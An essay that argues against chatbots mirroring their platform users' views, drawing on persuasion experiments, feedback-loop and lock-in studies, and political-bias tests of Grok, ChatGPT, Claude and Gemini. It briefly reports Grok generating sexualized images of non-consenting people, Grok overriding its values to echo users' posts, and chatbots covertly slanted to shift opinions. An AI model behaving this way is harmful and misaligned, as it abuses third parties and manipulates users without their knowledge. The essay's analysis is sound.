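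This is a good reply, and it saves the premise for a restricted version of mirroring. But all the safety in the example comes from the rule against hateful replies, which can't have come from the thread, because most people in the thread would have broken it. The same is true of a platform-wide average whenever the limits change what the chatbot says. A chatbot that gives the majority answer doesn't need a limit that most users' answers would stay within anyway.

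The limits on Grok came largely from governments. Since 2 December 2026, European Union law has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) adds that providers need adequate technical safeguards before they can offer a system there. The ban applies regardless of what users want. In Britain, Ofcom reports that xAI (by then SpaceXAI) restricted pornographic images in the standalone Grok service for users with British internet addresses after the regulator took up the matter. Users with the same tastes can therefore get different results depending on the laws where they live.

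However, legal limits have often come late. The European ban took effect almost a year after the images spread, and a gap in British legislation kept Ofcom from investigating how the standalone service created them. In the meantime the developer set the limits, and xAI's were weak. It limited image generation to subscribers on 9 January 2026 and restricted edits of real people on 15 January, but Common Sense Media found that revealing pictures were still fairly easy to obtain. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok produced sexualized images even when users said that the people in them had not consented.

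Fixed limits return some power to developers and governments, and either could misuse it by calling an unwelcome opinion unsafe. This is a serious drawback for a proposal that was supposed to take power away from developers. Keeping the limits few and public, and tying each one to a harm to particular people, would reduce the risk of misuse. Users can also help draw some of the lines, for example by judging when teasing on their platform becomes abuse, but they can't consent on behalf of a stranger in a photograph.

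The limits must also hold when they conflict with the instruction to mirror. In July 2025, Grok's instruction to reflect users' posts overrode the core values it was supposed to have. Training a model to mirror users carries a similar risk. In an experiment by Xing and colleagues, training on short, popular posts made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. A developer could check each finished reply with a separate program that never receives the instruction to mirror. The program would still make mistakes, and the developer would have to test it on hostile threads before release, because mirroring conflicts most with the limits there.

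## Whether a mirror spreads the views it copies

Users read what a chatbot writes, and if some of them change their minds as a result, the developer's next survey will measure an average that the chatbot helped to create. People who argue for mirroring leave out this effect when they treat users' opinions as something that a developer finds and then copies.

### Experiments with slanted chatbots

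A short conversation with a chatbot can move people's political opinions, at least for a few minutes. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to talk to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Without telling participants, they had instructed it to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, on a seven-point scale before and after learning about them with the model. In another, they acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

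Participants often moved towards the chatbot's side even when it wasn't their own. On topics that liberals tend to support, the odds of a larger shift against the topic were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, among both Democrats and Republicans. Democrats who discussed the budget with the conservative chatbot on average cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. The conversations averaged only about five exchanges. Just over half of the people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognized the slant. They seemed to move as much as those who didn't, but the sample was too small to be sure.

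About 81% of participants began by asking what the political topic was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion. A chatbot that mirrored its users could therefore influence people who only wanted an explanation. Chatbots that don't mirror their users can also influence opinions. The neutral chatbot moved both parties to the left on the liberal topics, and a chatbot that expressed its developer's opinions would spread those instead.

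An earlier experiment found a similar effect when people did the writing themselves. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested text for one side. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both considered small.

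A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in March 2026 and covered 2,582 people in two experiments. Its topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, on which people tend to have firmer views. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants who saw slanted suggestions ended up closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote unaided, by almost half a point on a five-point scale. This was true even of participants who accepted none of the suggestions, and a disclaimer about possible mistakes did little to reduce the shift.

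All of these studies measured opinions soon after the task, so they can't show whether the changes last. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) suggests that much of the effect may not last. In that study, 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes with a chatbot that either discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy or talked about cats and dogs. The political conversation made participants feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of that effect had gone when 924 of them returned a week later. Changes in policy opinions may fade more slowly or more quickly than warmth towards a party.

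### A view that starts at 55%

Even small effects could add up if they lasted and users met the same opinion repeatedly. The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures, not a forecast. Suppose that 55% of a platform's users think the country should admit fewer immigrants. In each round, every user reads the chatbot's answer on the subject once. The chatbot always gives the majority answer, and 5% of the users who disagree with it change their minds. Nobody moves the other way. Each round then multiplies the share of dissenters by 0.95, so after n rounds the view stands at

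1 − 0.45 × 0.95^n.

By copying the view of a narrow majority, the chatbot increases that majority to about 57% after one round and 73% after ten.

Giving the majority answer can also make a developer's mistaken belief about users come true. Suppose only 45% of users hold a view, but the developer thinks most do because its supporters post more. If the chatbot gives this answer to everyone, 50.4% of users hold the view after two rounds. A careful survey at that point would find a majority, making the developer's original belief look correct.

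Matching the distribution avoids this drift under certain conditions. The chatbot now argues for fewer immigrants in 55% of its answers and against in 45%, drawing an answer separately for each user. In the first round, it wins 0.45 × 0.55 × 5% of all users over to the view, or about 1.24%, and turns the same share against it (0.55 × 0.45 × 5%). The two are equal because, although more people hold the view, they are less likely to hear the opposing argument. The expected change is zero whatever the starting share, and on a large platform the actual change would be close to zero too.

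That balance depends on the chatbot drawing a separate answer for each user. It might instead draw one answer per round and give it to everybody, for example if it relied on the same day's posts for all its answers. The expected change would still be zero, but the view would rise by 2.25 points in some rounds and fall by 2.75 in others. After ten rounds it would typically be about 8 points away from where it started. Over a very long time, one side would win over almost everyone by luck.

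The balance also requires both sides to be equally persuasive. If arguments for fewer immigrants converted 5% of the people who disagreed and opposing arguments converted only 4%, support for fewer immigrants would rise to about 57.5% in ten rounds. Differences like this are likely, because people don't trust a chatbot equally. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot tried to talk people out of misconceptions. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points if the researchers had first strongly warned them that the chatbot was biased against their party. The published version adds that the warning made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. Users who think that Grok is against them may therefore be harder to convert, and may stop asking it.

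A chatbot that gives the majority view probably sways mainly the users who disagree with it. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed. But only 83 people took part, and the difference could be due to chance.

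A 5% conversion rate is plausible for the minutes after a conversation on a topic that people don't care much about, but it is probably much too high as a lasting effect on immigration. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, AI-written arguments shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4% of the scale's full length. This isn't the same as converting that percentage of opponents, since many people can move a little without changing sides. In the social media experiment, the favourable assistant raised the share who approved by 10 percentage points, which is about 15% of the people who would otherwise not have approved.

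The most important assumption is that converts keep their new opinion. If half of all the converts returned to their old opinion each round, support for the view would level off at about 59% instead of rising past 73% towards unanimity. The calculation also ignores everything else that changes minds, such as friends, news and events, which could weaken or strengthen the chatbot's effect.

### Replies that become training data

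A chatbot's answers can also return to it through training data. A user posts or quotes a reply, others repeat it, and the developer later collects this text to train the next model. Jakesch and colleagues warned of such a loop in 2023. In *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, Kirschenbaum (2026) argues that Grok is especially suited to it because its replies appear on X like any other post, where people can like and repost them, even to make fun of them. The piece is commentary and includes no measurements.

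The loop can distort a developer's picture of opinion even if no user changes their mind. Suppose that 55% of users' posts favour a view, that all of the chatbot's replies favour it, and that the replies make up 10% of the collected text. The collection is then 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 100% = 59.5% in favour. The distortion on X is probably smaller at present. Musk has said that X gets more than 100 million posts and videos a day, and Grok may write about a million replies, or roughly 1%. That share would raise the figure only from 55% to 55.45%, although it could rise further on subjects that users often ask Grok about. The developer can remove replies from Grok's own account, but it can't easily remove posts in which users paraphrase them.

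Training can enlarge a slant as well as preserve it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a slant from people to a program and back to people. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants then judged sets of faces and saw the program's answer after giving their own. Before seeing any of its answers, they had chosen "more sad" about 50% of the time. By the last block of trials, their first answers were "more sad" 61% of the time. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the program's, the slant didn't grow.

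The program exaggerated because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3% slant, its slant stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same slant, it chose "more sad" every time. If a program can't predict who will say what, it makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer. For the same reason, a model trained on users who disagree may give the majority answer if its developer rewards single best guesses, even though the developer wanted it to match the distribution of views. But judging faces quickly is very different from holding a political opinion, and people may resist a chatbot more when they care about the subject.

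### What the lock-in study found

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this kind of feedback might entrench beliefs across a whole population. It combines a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations, which provide very different kinds of evidence.

In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the effect of immigration on wages. Each person makes noisy observations and tells the chatbot what they believe. The chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People don't realize that its answer already includes their own belief, so they treat it as independent evidence and count the same evidence twice. In the next round, the chatbot learns from their revised beliefs.

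Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated certainty in full. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to settle on the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.1, the product of the group size and the two weights is 1. Each person's evidence returns to each of the 100 people at a hundredth of its strength, so the group as a whole receives all of it again. With slightly larger weights, the early evidence grows with every repetition and new observations can't outweigh it. The group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer, even though the chatbot never favoured a side.

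The weights would probably shrink as the group grew, so the condition is harder to meet on a platform with millions of users than it looks. If the chatbot reported a plain average with no more certainty than one person has, λ₁ would be 1 / (N − 1) and the product would be λ₂. For the condition to hold, users would then have to give the chatbot's answer more weight than its stated certainty warranted. The danger in the model therefore comes largely from a chatbot that sounds as sure as a million people combined, when those people have been listening to it. The theorem also concerns questions with a true answer. A population could become just as entrenched in its view of how many immigrants a country should admit, but nobody could show mathematically that this view was wrong.

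In the simulation, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with different opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority whom they consulted in every round and whose opinions came from the group. On all four topics, including whether a falling population is good for future generations, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion. But they had no new outside evidence, and the researchers had told them to consult the authority and how much to trust it. Language models also tend to understate how much real people disagree. The simulation shows that lock-in can occur among copies of such a model, but it is weak evidence about people.

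The only human data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. Over time, ideas about morality, politics and religion became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates for which there was enough data. Among the most active 1% of users, the updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant.

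The changes at the update dates are suggestive, since most other influences on conversations would not shift on those days. But the researchers say they aren't certain what caused the changes. For example, people might have brought different tasks to an updated model. The measure also covers which ideas people mention, not which side they take, so two users who argue only about immigration would look alike even if they disagreed completely. The data give some reason to look for lock-in, but they don't show that a chatbot has moved its users towards the majority view among them.

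### How far Grok's replies reach

On X, the strongest evidence against a large effect is that few people see any given reply. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' data got only 44 views, and users made 79.8% of their requests inside existing threads, where casual readers are unlikely to find the answer. Repeated exposure also seems much rarer than the illustration assumed, since most users appeared in the sample just once and only 1.46% appeared five or more times. If only one dissenter in ten read the chatbot's answer in each round, the view that started at 55% would reach about 57% after ten rounds instead of 73%.

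Half of the replies got at least 44 views, which can still add up to a large audience. If the same was true in August 2025, when users called on Grok about a million times a day, and Grok answered each time, its replies drew at least 22 million views a day. Most replies weren't about a contested opinion, and they covered many subjects in many languages, so few users would have seen the same opinion often. But among users who made several requests, 18.6% of requests were for a view or for help in a debate, compared with 10.3% among those who made only one.

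People who only read a reply may be influenced too. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 4,829 people in which reading AI-written messages shifted attitudes, even on polarized policies such as an assault weapons ban. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that a conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. But those messages were written to persuade, and participants were asked to read them, whereas someone scrolling through X can skip Grok's reply.

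Bobek and colleagues' data cover only the first months after X users could tag Grok, and habits may have changed since. The data also leave out private conversations in Grok's app and on its website, which may be longer and more like the ones in the experiments. Grok may also influence users who never ask it anything. Kirschenbaum quotes Musk's announcement that Grok would read every post on X to choose what each user sees. If a model with the majority's leaning also favoured the majority's posts, it could influence users who never read its replies, but none of these studies measured that effect.

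X could measure the size of the effect by having Grok withhold verdicts on immigration from a random group of users for some months, then surveying them and everyone else. Qiu and colleagues recommend randomized tests of this kind and point out that the companies that run chatbots are best placed to carry them out.

### Users and outsiders

A platform's views can also reach people who don't use it. In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was a better role model than Jesus, and Kirschenbaum recounts how screenshots spread and major newspapers and magazines wrote about it. Those readers mostly encountered the claim as a joke. The views can spread more directly through Grok's own website and app, where people can ask for its opinion without seeing any posts from X.

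For these people, even matching the distribution isn't neutral. Suppose that 55% of the platform's users but only 40% of the public want fewer immigrants, and that the chatbot gives the public the same mix of answers as it gives users. If each answer still converts 5% of the people who disagree with it, the expected change in the public's share per round is

0.05 × (platform's share − public's share).

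The share of the public holding the platform's majority view rises by 0.75 points in the first round, and from 40% to about 46% after ten rounds. If the chatbot gave everyone the majority answer, the share would rise to about 64% over the same ten rounds. The expected change is zero only when readers have the same mix of opinions as the people the chatbot copies. Even on the platform, the two mixes can differ. If the developer matches the distribution of posts instead of people, users who rarely post will drift towards the views of those who post a lot.

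A chatbot that spreads views among its platform's users undermines the reason for mirroring those users. In the illustration, 18 of the 73 percentage points came from the chatbot's influence, so the developer could no longer claim that users had formed the whole majority on their own. Outsiders have a different complaint, because their opinions never counted towards the average. Even if users have a better claim than the developer to decide what the chatbot says, that doesn't entitle them to influence everyone else through it.

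## What developers aim for instead

The argument for mirroring starts from the premise that a chatbot cannot avoid expressing views on contested questions. If so, its developer has to choose whose views it expresses, and the platform's users are a natural choice. In June 2026, the Washington Post tested six models with political questions that researchers had designed to show where chatbots stand on divisive issues. The newspaper used no personalization and limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The figures below for four of the models come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and, for right-leaning answers, from *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* in The Western Journal, a conservative outlet.

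| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Only right-leaning arguments | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

All the other answers from Claude and Gemini presented both sides. Gemini's result confirms that the premise holds only in its weaker form. A chatbot can usually avoid giving a verdict, even in 30 words, but it still has to choose which arguments to include. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. Other developers might reasonably have left that argument out.

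The table's percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Grok gave 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, a difference too small to show a lean in either direction. On trans rights, it gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's public stance, and The Decoder suspects that someone intervened. One matching answer is weak evidence of intervention, and without a survey of X's users, nobody can tell whether the answer also matched their view.

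GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup. A chatbot that mirrored the American majority would have argued for it and been just as one-sided.

### Objectivity as a default

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The company told Fox News that ChatGPT should "assume an objective point of view" on political questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which behaviors can be overridden. A few hard rules, mostly about serious harm, apply whatever a user or an outside developer wants. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. Tone and style are looser defaults that the model can adjust in response to hints.

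Someone who complains in slang about a senator might therefore get a casual reply, but they would have to ask for a hostile account of the senator's record. OpenAI wants the request to be explicit so that the change of viewpoint stays visible. The rule excludes sycophancy, and also excludes mirroring a platform's users unless somebody openly instructs the model to do it.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, and the model still should not infer one from what a person seems to want to hear, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

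The company also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This partly addresses the worry about developers' power that made mirroring attractive, but it wouldn't stop an unintended slant from entering through the training text or the raters' choices.

OpenAI tests its models against the document with a set of scenarios called Model Spec Evals, and it measures political bias separately. It told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show detectable political bias. That figure is hard to compare with the Post's 80%, since most people ask ChatGPT about things other than contested political questions. Still, if 80% of its answers to those questions were biased, both figures could be right only if the questions made up fewer than one in 8,000 responses. More probably, the company and the newspaper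 count different things as bias. A brief answer that argues only for higher taxes on the wealthy is one-sided by the Post's method, but a detector built to find loaded language might not flag it.

Objectivity is also an incomplete instruction. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that a text can mislead even if every statement in it is true, for example by leaving out important facts or choosing unusual cases. A chatbot that cited only the studies in which immigration lowers wages could mislead users even if it described each one accurately. Someone still has to decide which facts matter most, and Stray doubts that developers can use "objectivity" to make that choice.

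### Even-handedness, truth and neutrality

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, trains its models on a written constitution of principles. In politics, it aims for even-handedness, which means treating opposing views with equal care, depth and willingness to help. This standard applies across requests as well as within a single answer. If Musk was right that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Biden but not one praising Trump, ChatGPT failed this standard. A chatbot could meet it by writing both poems or declining both.

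Anthropic built an automated test of political even-handedness and ran it on its own and its rivals' models. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* gives the scores as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. A company can unintentionally design a test that favours its own products, so it is somewhat reassuring that two rivals scored higher. Anthropic acknowledged that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

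Grok's high score and the Post's finding that it gave one-sided answers 73% of the time can both be right, because the Post tested a later version and used a different standard. A chatbot that takes the left's side on taxes and the right's side on trans rights gives a one-sided answer each time, but it could still help a conservative and a liberal equally well when each asks for a speech.

xAI's aim of truth gives Grok no instruction on questions of value, but Grok sometimes gives a verdict on them anyway. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Fox News described a social media post that compared four chatbots' yes-or-no answers on whether Trump was right to authorize the strike. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Gemini and Claude declined to choose. The answer depends partly on how much risk to civilians a person thinks a government may accept.

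Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that when researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. A chatbot designed to be truthful might change its answers when the evidence changes, but an election result is not evidence about taxes or abortion.

In 2025, the American government set its own standard when Trump signed an executive order requiring the models that federal agencies buy to be neutral. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall wrote that the administration's effort to free AI from "ideological bias" did not yet come with guidance on how to define or measure that bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. The lack of a definition matters more for a government standard than for a company's. Customers who disagree with OpenAI's idea of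 objectivity can use another chatbot, but if officials can decide case by case what counts as ideological, they can pressure every company that wants government contracts.

### Approval from every side

Stray proposes a definition of neutrality that a developer could test. A chatbot's answer about a controversy should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, with the same percentage approving on every side. Survey respondents judge whether the answer represents their view fairly among others, not whether it is the answer they want. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and presents it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

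Suppose 60% of a platform's users support a policy and 40% oppose it, and a developer surveys both groups about three draft answers.

| Draft | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 69% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 65% | 68% |

Draft A has the highest average because it pleases the larger group. Draft B is the only one with equal approval, but both groups prefer C to B, so insisting on exact equality would make everyone worse off. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which favours C, where both groups reach 65%. Under either wording, the two groups count equally, whereas an average over users gives the larger group more weight.

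Unlike mirroring, the method has users judge whether an answer is fair to them, but they don't dictate its conclusion. A developer couldn't survey people about every reply, so Stray suggests training a model to predict their judgements, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices.

It is less clear who the sides are. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. He warns that someone could trick the system into treating a fringe view as a common one, for instance by planting text in the training data. On the most divisive subjects, even a careful answer might satisfy only 20% of each side, because committed partisans tend to see balanced reporting as biased against them. They could also withhold approval to push the next draft in their direction.

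Stray rejects the simpler goal of a chatbot that never changes anyone's mind. He cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with several models raised people's intention to vote for Biden by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model until that effect disappeared, but it might then withhold a good argument, or lie, to keep a user from reconsidering. He would accept persuasion if people on all sides agreed that the presentation was fair.

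A defender of mirroring might argue that nobody needs a single fair chatbot if every platform has one that speaks for its own community. Stray places Grok in this tradition of separate voices, but objects that the tradition leads people into comfortable bubbles and that no product designer can work out the right stance on every dispute in every country. Language models have given different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. A platform with users in both countries would need an answer for both, and averaging the two groups' views would not produce a meaningful one.

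### Why no test of slant is neutral

Measuring slant requires someone to judge it, and the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College asked the public. The lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans gave 180,126 ratings of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the perceived lean shrank, especially among Republicans, and people were more satisfied with the answers.

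These ratings are useful because people from both parties made them, but they measure how biased a chatbot seems. If many people associate a well-supported fact with one party, a chatbot that states it will look biased. A developer who trained a model only to seem less biased would sometimes have to make it less accurate.

Using a language model to judge a chatbot's answers avoids the cost of a survey but adds the model's own political bias to the ratings. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model that misses so much far-right content could rate a far-right answer as moderate.

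Other researchers use questionnaires that match voters with parties. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) describes a test based on a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election. The test placed the models in the centre or to the left. The result depends on which parties stand for election. An answer near the middle of Danish politics could be well to the left in the United States, so a chatbot with users in both countries can't be centrist in both.

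The Decoder objects to sorting answers into left and right at all. It argues that on some topics in the Post's test, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, and that a chatbot that gave this position equal room would be treating facts or rights as matters of opinion. People will disagree about which topics those are, particularly when the conflict is with a right. But the objection shows that a low slant score isn't always good.

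Some tests count slant together with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a study by the company Forum AI, 90% of four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many were biased.

Slant can still be measured. Gemini was the most neutral model in the Post's test, among the Polarization Research Lab's raters and on Anthropic's scale, although the three used different versions and judges. A flaw in one method is unlikely to explain that agreement. Results can also change with the settings. Convovo found that Grok mostly chose Republicans when search was switched on.

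A developer who measures slant as distance from the average user has decided to call that user neutral. By this measure, a balanced answer about the death penalty would count as biased on any platform where most users support it. A defender of mirroring could argue that users' average opinion is at least a definite standard, while neutrality is a matter of taste, but choosing that standard is also a judgment.

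### Asking a sample of the public

Developers come closest to mirroring the average user when they consult the public. Before one revision of its Model Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, though it acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. It later developed a process for gathering public input called collective alignment, which led to several improvements in the September 2025 version, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Public input was only one source of changes in that update, which also covered other matters, including systems that act on a user's behalf.

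OpenAI still decides which suggestions to adopt. It says dozens of its staff have written parts of the document and a broad group inside the company approves each revision. Consultation therefore reduces the developer's power only as much as the developer allows. A defender of mirroring could fairly complain that OpenAI can ignore the public's answers, which it could not do if its chatbot really mirrored its users.

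Like a survey, consultation still has advantages over collecting posts, since everyone gets the same question and heavy posters get no extra weight. People can also say how a chatbot should treat those who disagree with them, a subject that almost never comes up in angry replies about abortion.

Developers can also ask users a different question. A developer could ask 1,000 users "Should abortion be legal?" and have the chatbot repeat the majority's answer, which would be mirroring with better data. Or it could ask "What should the chatbot do when someone asks whether abortion should be legal?" A user with strong views might answer yes to the first question and still want the chatbot to set out both sides. A developer that infers the second answer from the first may attribute to users a wish they don't have.

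### Vaccines, abortion and a joke

The table applies each aim to three requests. The entries follow from the stated aims, which real models often fail to meet. For example, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not fully reflect the revised Model Spec.

| Aim | Do vaccines cause autism? | Should abortion be legal? | A joke in a hostile thread |
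|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | No, if most users believe that | The majority's verdict | Whatever most users would post |
| Matching the distribution | "Yes" as often as users believe it | Each verdict as often as users hold it | An insult as often as users would write one |
| OpenAI's objectivity | No, with the evidence | The main positions, unless the user asks for one side | A joke, but not a hateful one |
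| Anthropic's even-handedness | Left to a separate standard of accuracy | Each side's case, with equal care | Equal willingness to joke about either side |
| xAI's truth-seeking | No, with the evidence | The relevant facts, but no rule for a verdict | No guidance |
| The US government's neutrality | No, if officials treat the matter as factual | No partisan verdict | No partisan joke |
| Maximum equal approval | No, perhaps with a fair account of why some people disagree | An answer that each side finds fair | No guidance unless the thread has political sides |

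Scientists have studied vaccines and autism extensively and found no causal link. A chatbot that gave the majority answer would get this right on most platforms, but only because most users are right. If 15% of users believed in the link and the chatbot gave each answer as often as users believed it, it would tell 15 of every 100 people who asked that vaccines cause autism. A chatbot that followed OpenAI's aim would give the correct answer regardless of what users believe. OpenAI's August 2026 revision also clarified how models should handle questions with false premises, such as "Why do vaccines cause autism?"

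Equal approval works less well for the claim that vaccines cause autism. Stray discusses the similar question of whether the earth is flat. He thinks most people don't need to hear the case for a flat earth, but a chatbot should include it for a user who believes it or when an important policy depends on the question. He hopes the better arguments would win. Vaccination is an important policy, so under his rule a chatbot could present the full case for the autism claim to parents who had never taken it seriously. Believers might also approve only of answers that leave the question open, while everyone else might approve only of answers that reject the claim. The answer with the highest equal approval from both groups could then be a vague one. Developers need a standard of accuracy that approval can't override.

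These aims differ most from mirroring on the abortion question. As Hall said about political questions, "You have to take the facts, and then you have to add your values". Here that means weighing a fetus's moral status against a woman's right to decide about her own body. A summary of the main positions shows that step, which the majority's verdict alone would hide. The chatbot still has to choose which argument comes first and how much room each gets. Equal approval is a good check on those choices, because opponents of abortion are well placed to notice when a summary makes their case sound weak.

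OpenAI's rule allows a user who wants more than a summary to ask for the strongest case for one side. The answer then reflects a view the user knowingly requested, so the developer doesn't need to know what the average user thinks.

Suppose people in a public thread are mocking a man for his religion and spelling, and one of them tags the chatbot and asks it to join in with a joke. Standards of political neutrality are almost no help here, because a chatbot that insulted people of every religion equally would be even-handed but still abusive.

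In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) banned hateful content about protected groups, and no user or outside developer could lift the ban. It also banned abuse of individuals, except when explicitly requested. In one of the document's examples, a professor asks for a roast, and the model may joke about the professor's height and hairline. In another, a user wants taunts aimed at a gay schoolmate, and the model declines but offers to help with jokes that put nobody down.

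These rules would exclude the joke about the man's religion but might allow one about his spelling, since someone explicitly asked for it. But unlike the professor, the man in the thread didn't ask to be the target. Relying on the user's request works well in a private chat, where the user is often the only person affected. On a public platform, a developer should also consider whether the target has agreed. A chatbot could still reply with a joke about the thread, or about how badly chatbots spell.

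### Where users' views still count

A chatbot that doesn't take its judgments from the average user can still adapt to users' preferences. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules in October 2026 on the grounds that good style depends on the user's language, culture and individual preferences. Infobae gives the example of someone comparing job offers. If the person has mentioned wanting predictable hours, the model can take that into account, provided it makes that assumption clear and lets the person correct it.

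The same approach suits a social platform. A chatbot on X could learn from users to keep replies short, and learn which abbreviations they understand and which running jokes they enjoy. It could use local spelling, forms of address and units of measurement, and explain abortion law using terms people in the user's country know. Copying users is reasonable here because a convention is often right simply by being shared. For example, "the shed" is the right name for a forum's annual meeting if everyone there calls it that.

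Common usage can't settle every question of manners, since a word that most users find harmless may be a slur to the people it describes. A developer should ask those people too, and give their answers more weight than a simple average would.

Surveys of users are still useful for reporting what people on X think, and they can also help the developer discover which positions a summary needs to include. Readers on each side can check that the summary describes those positions fairly.
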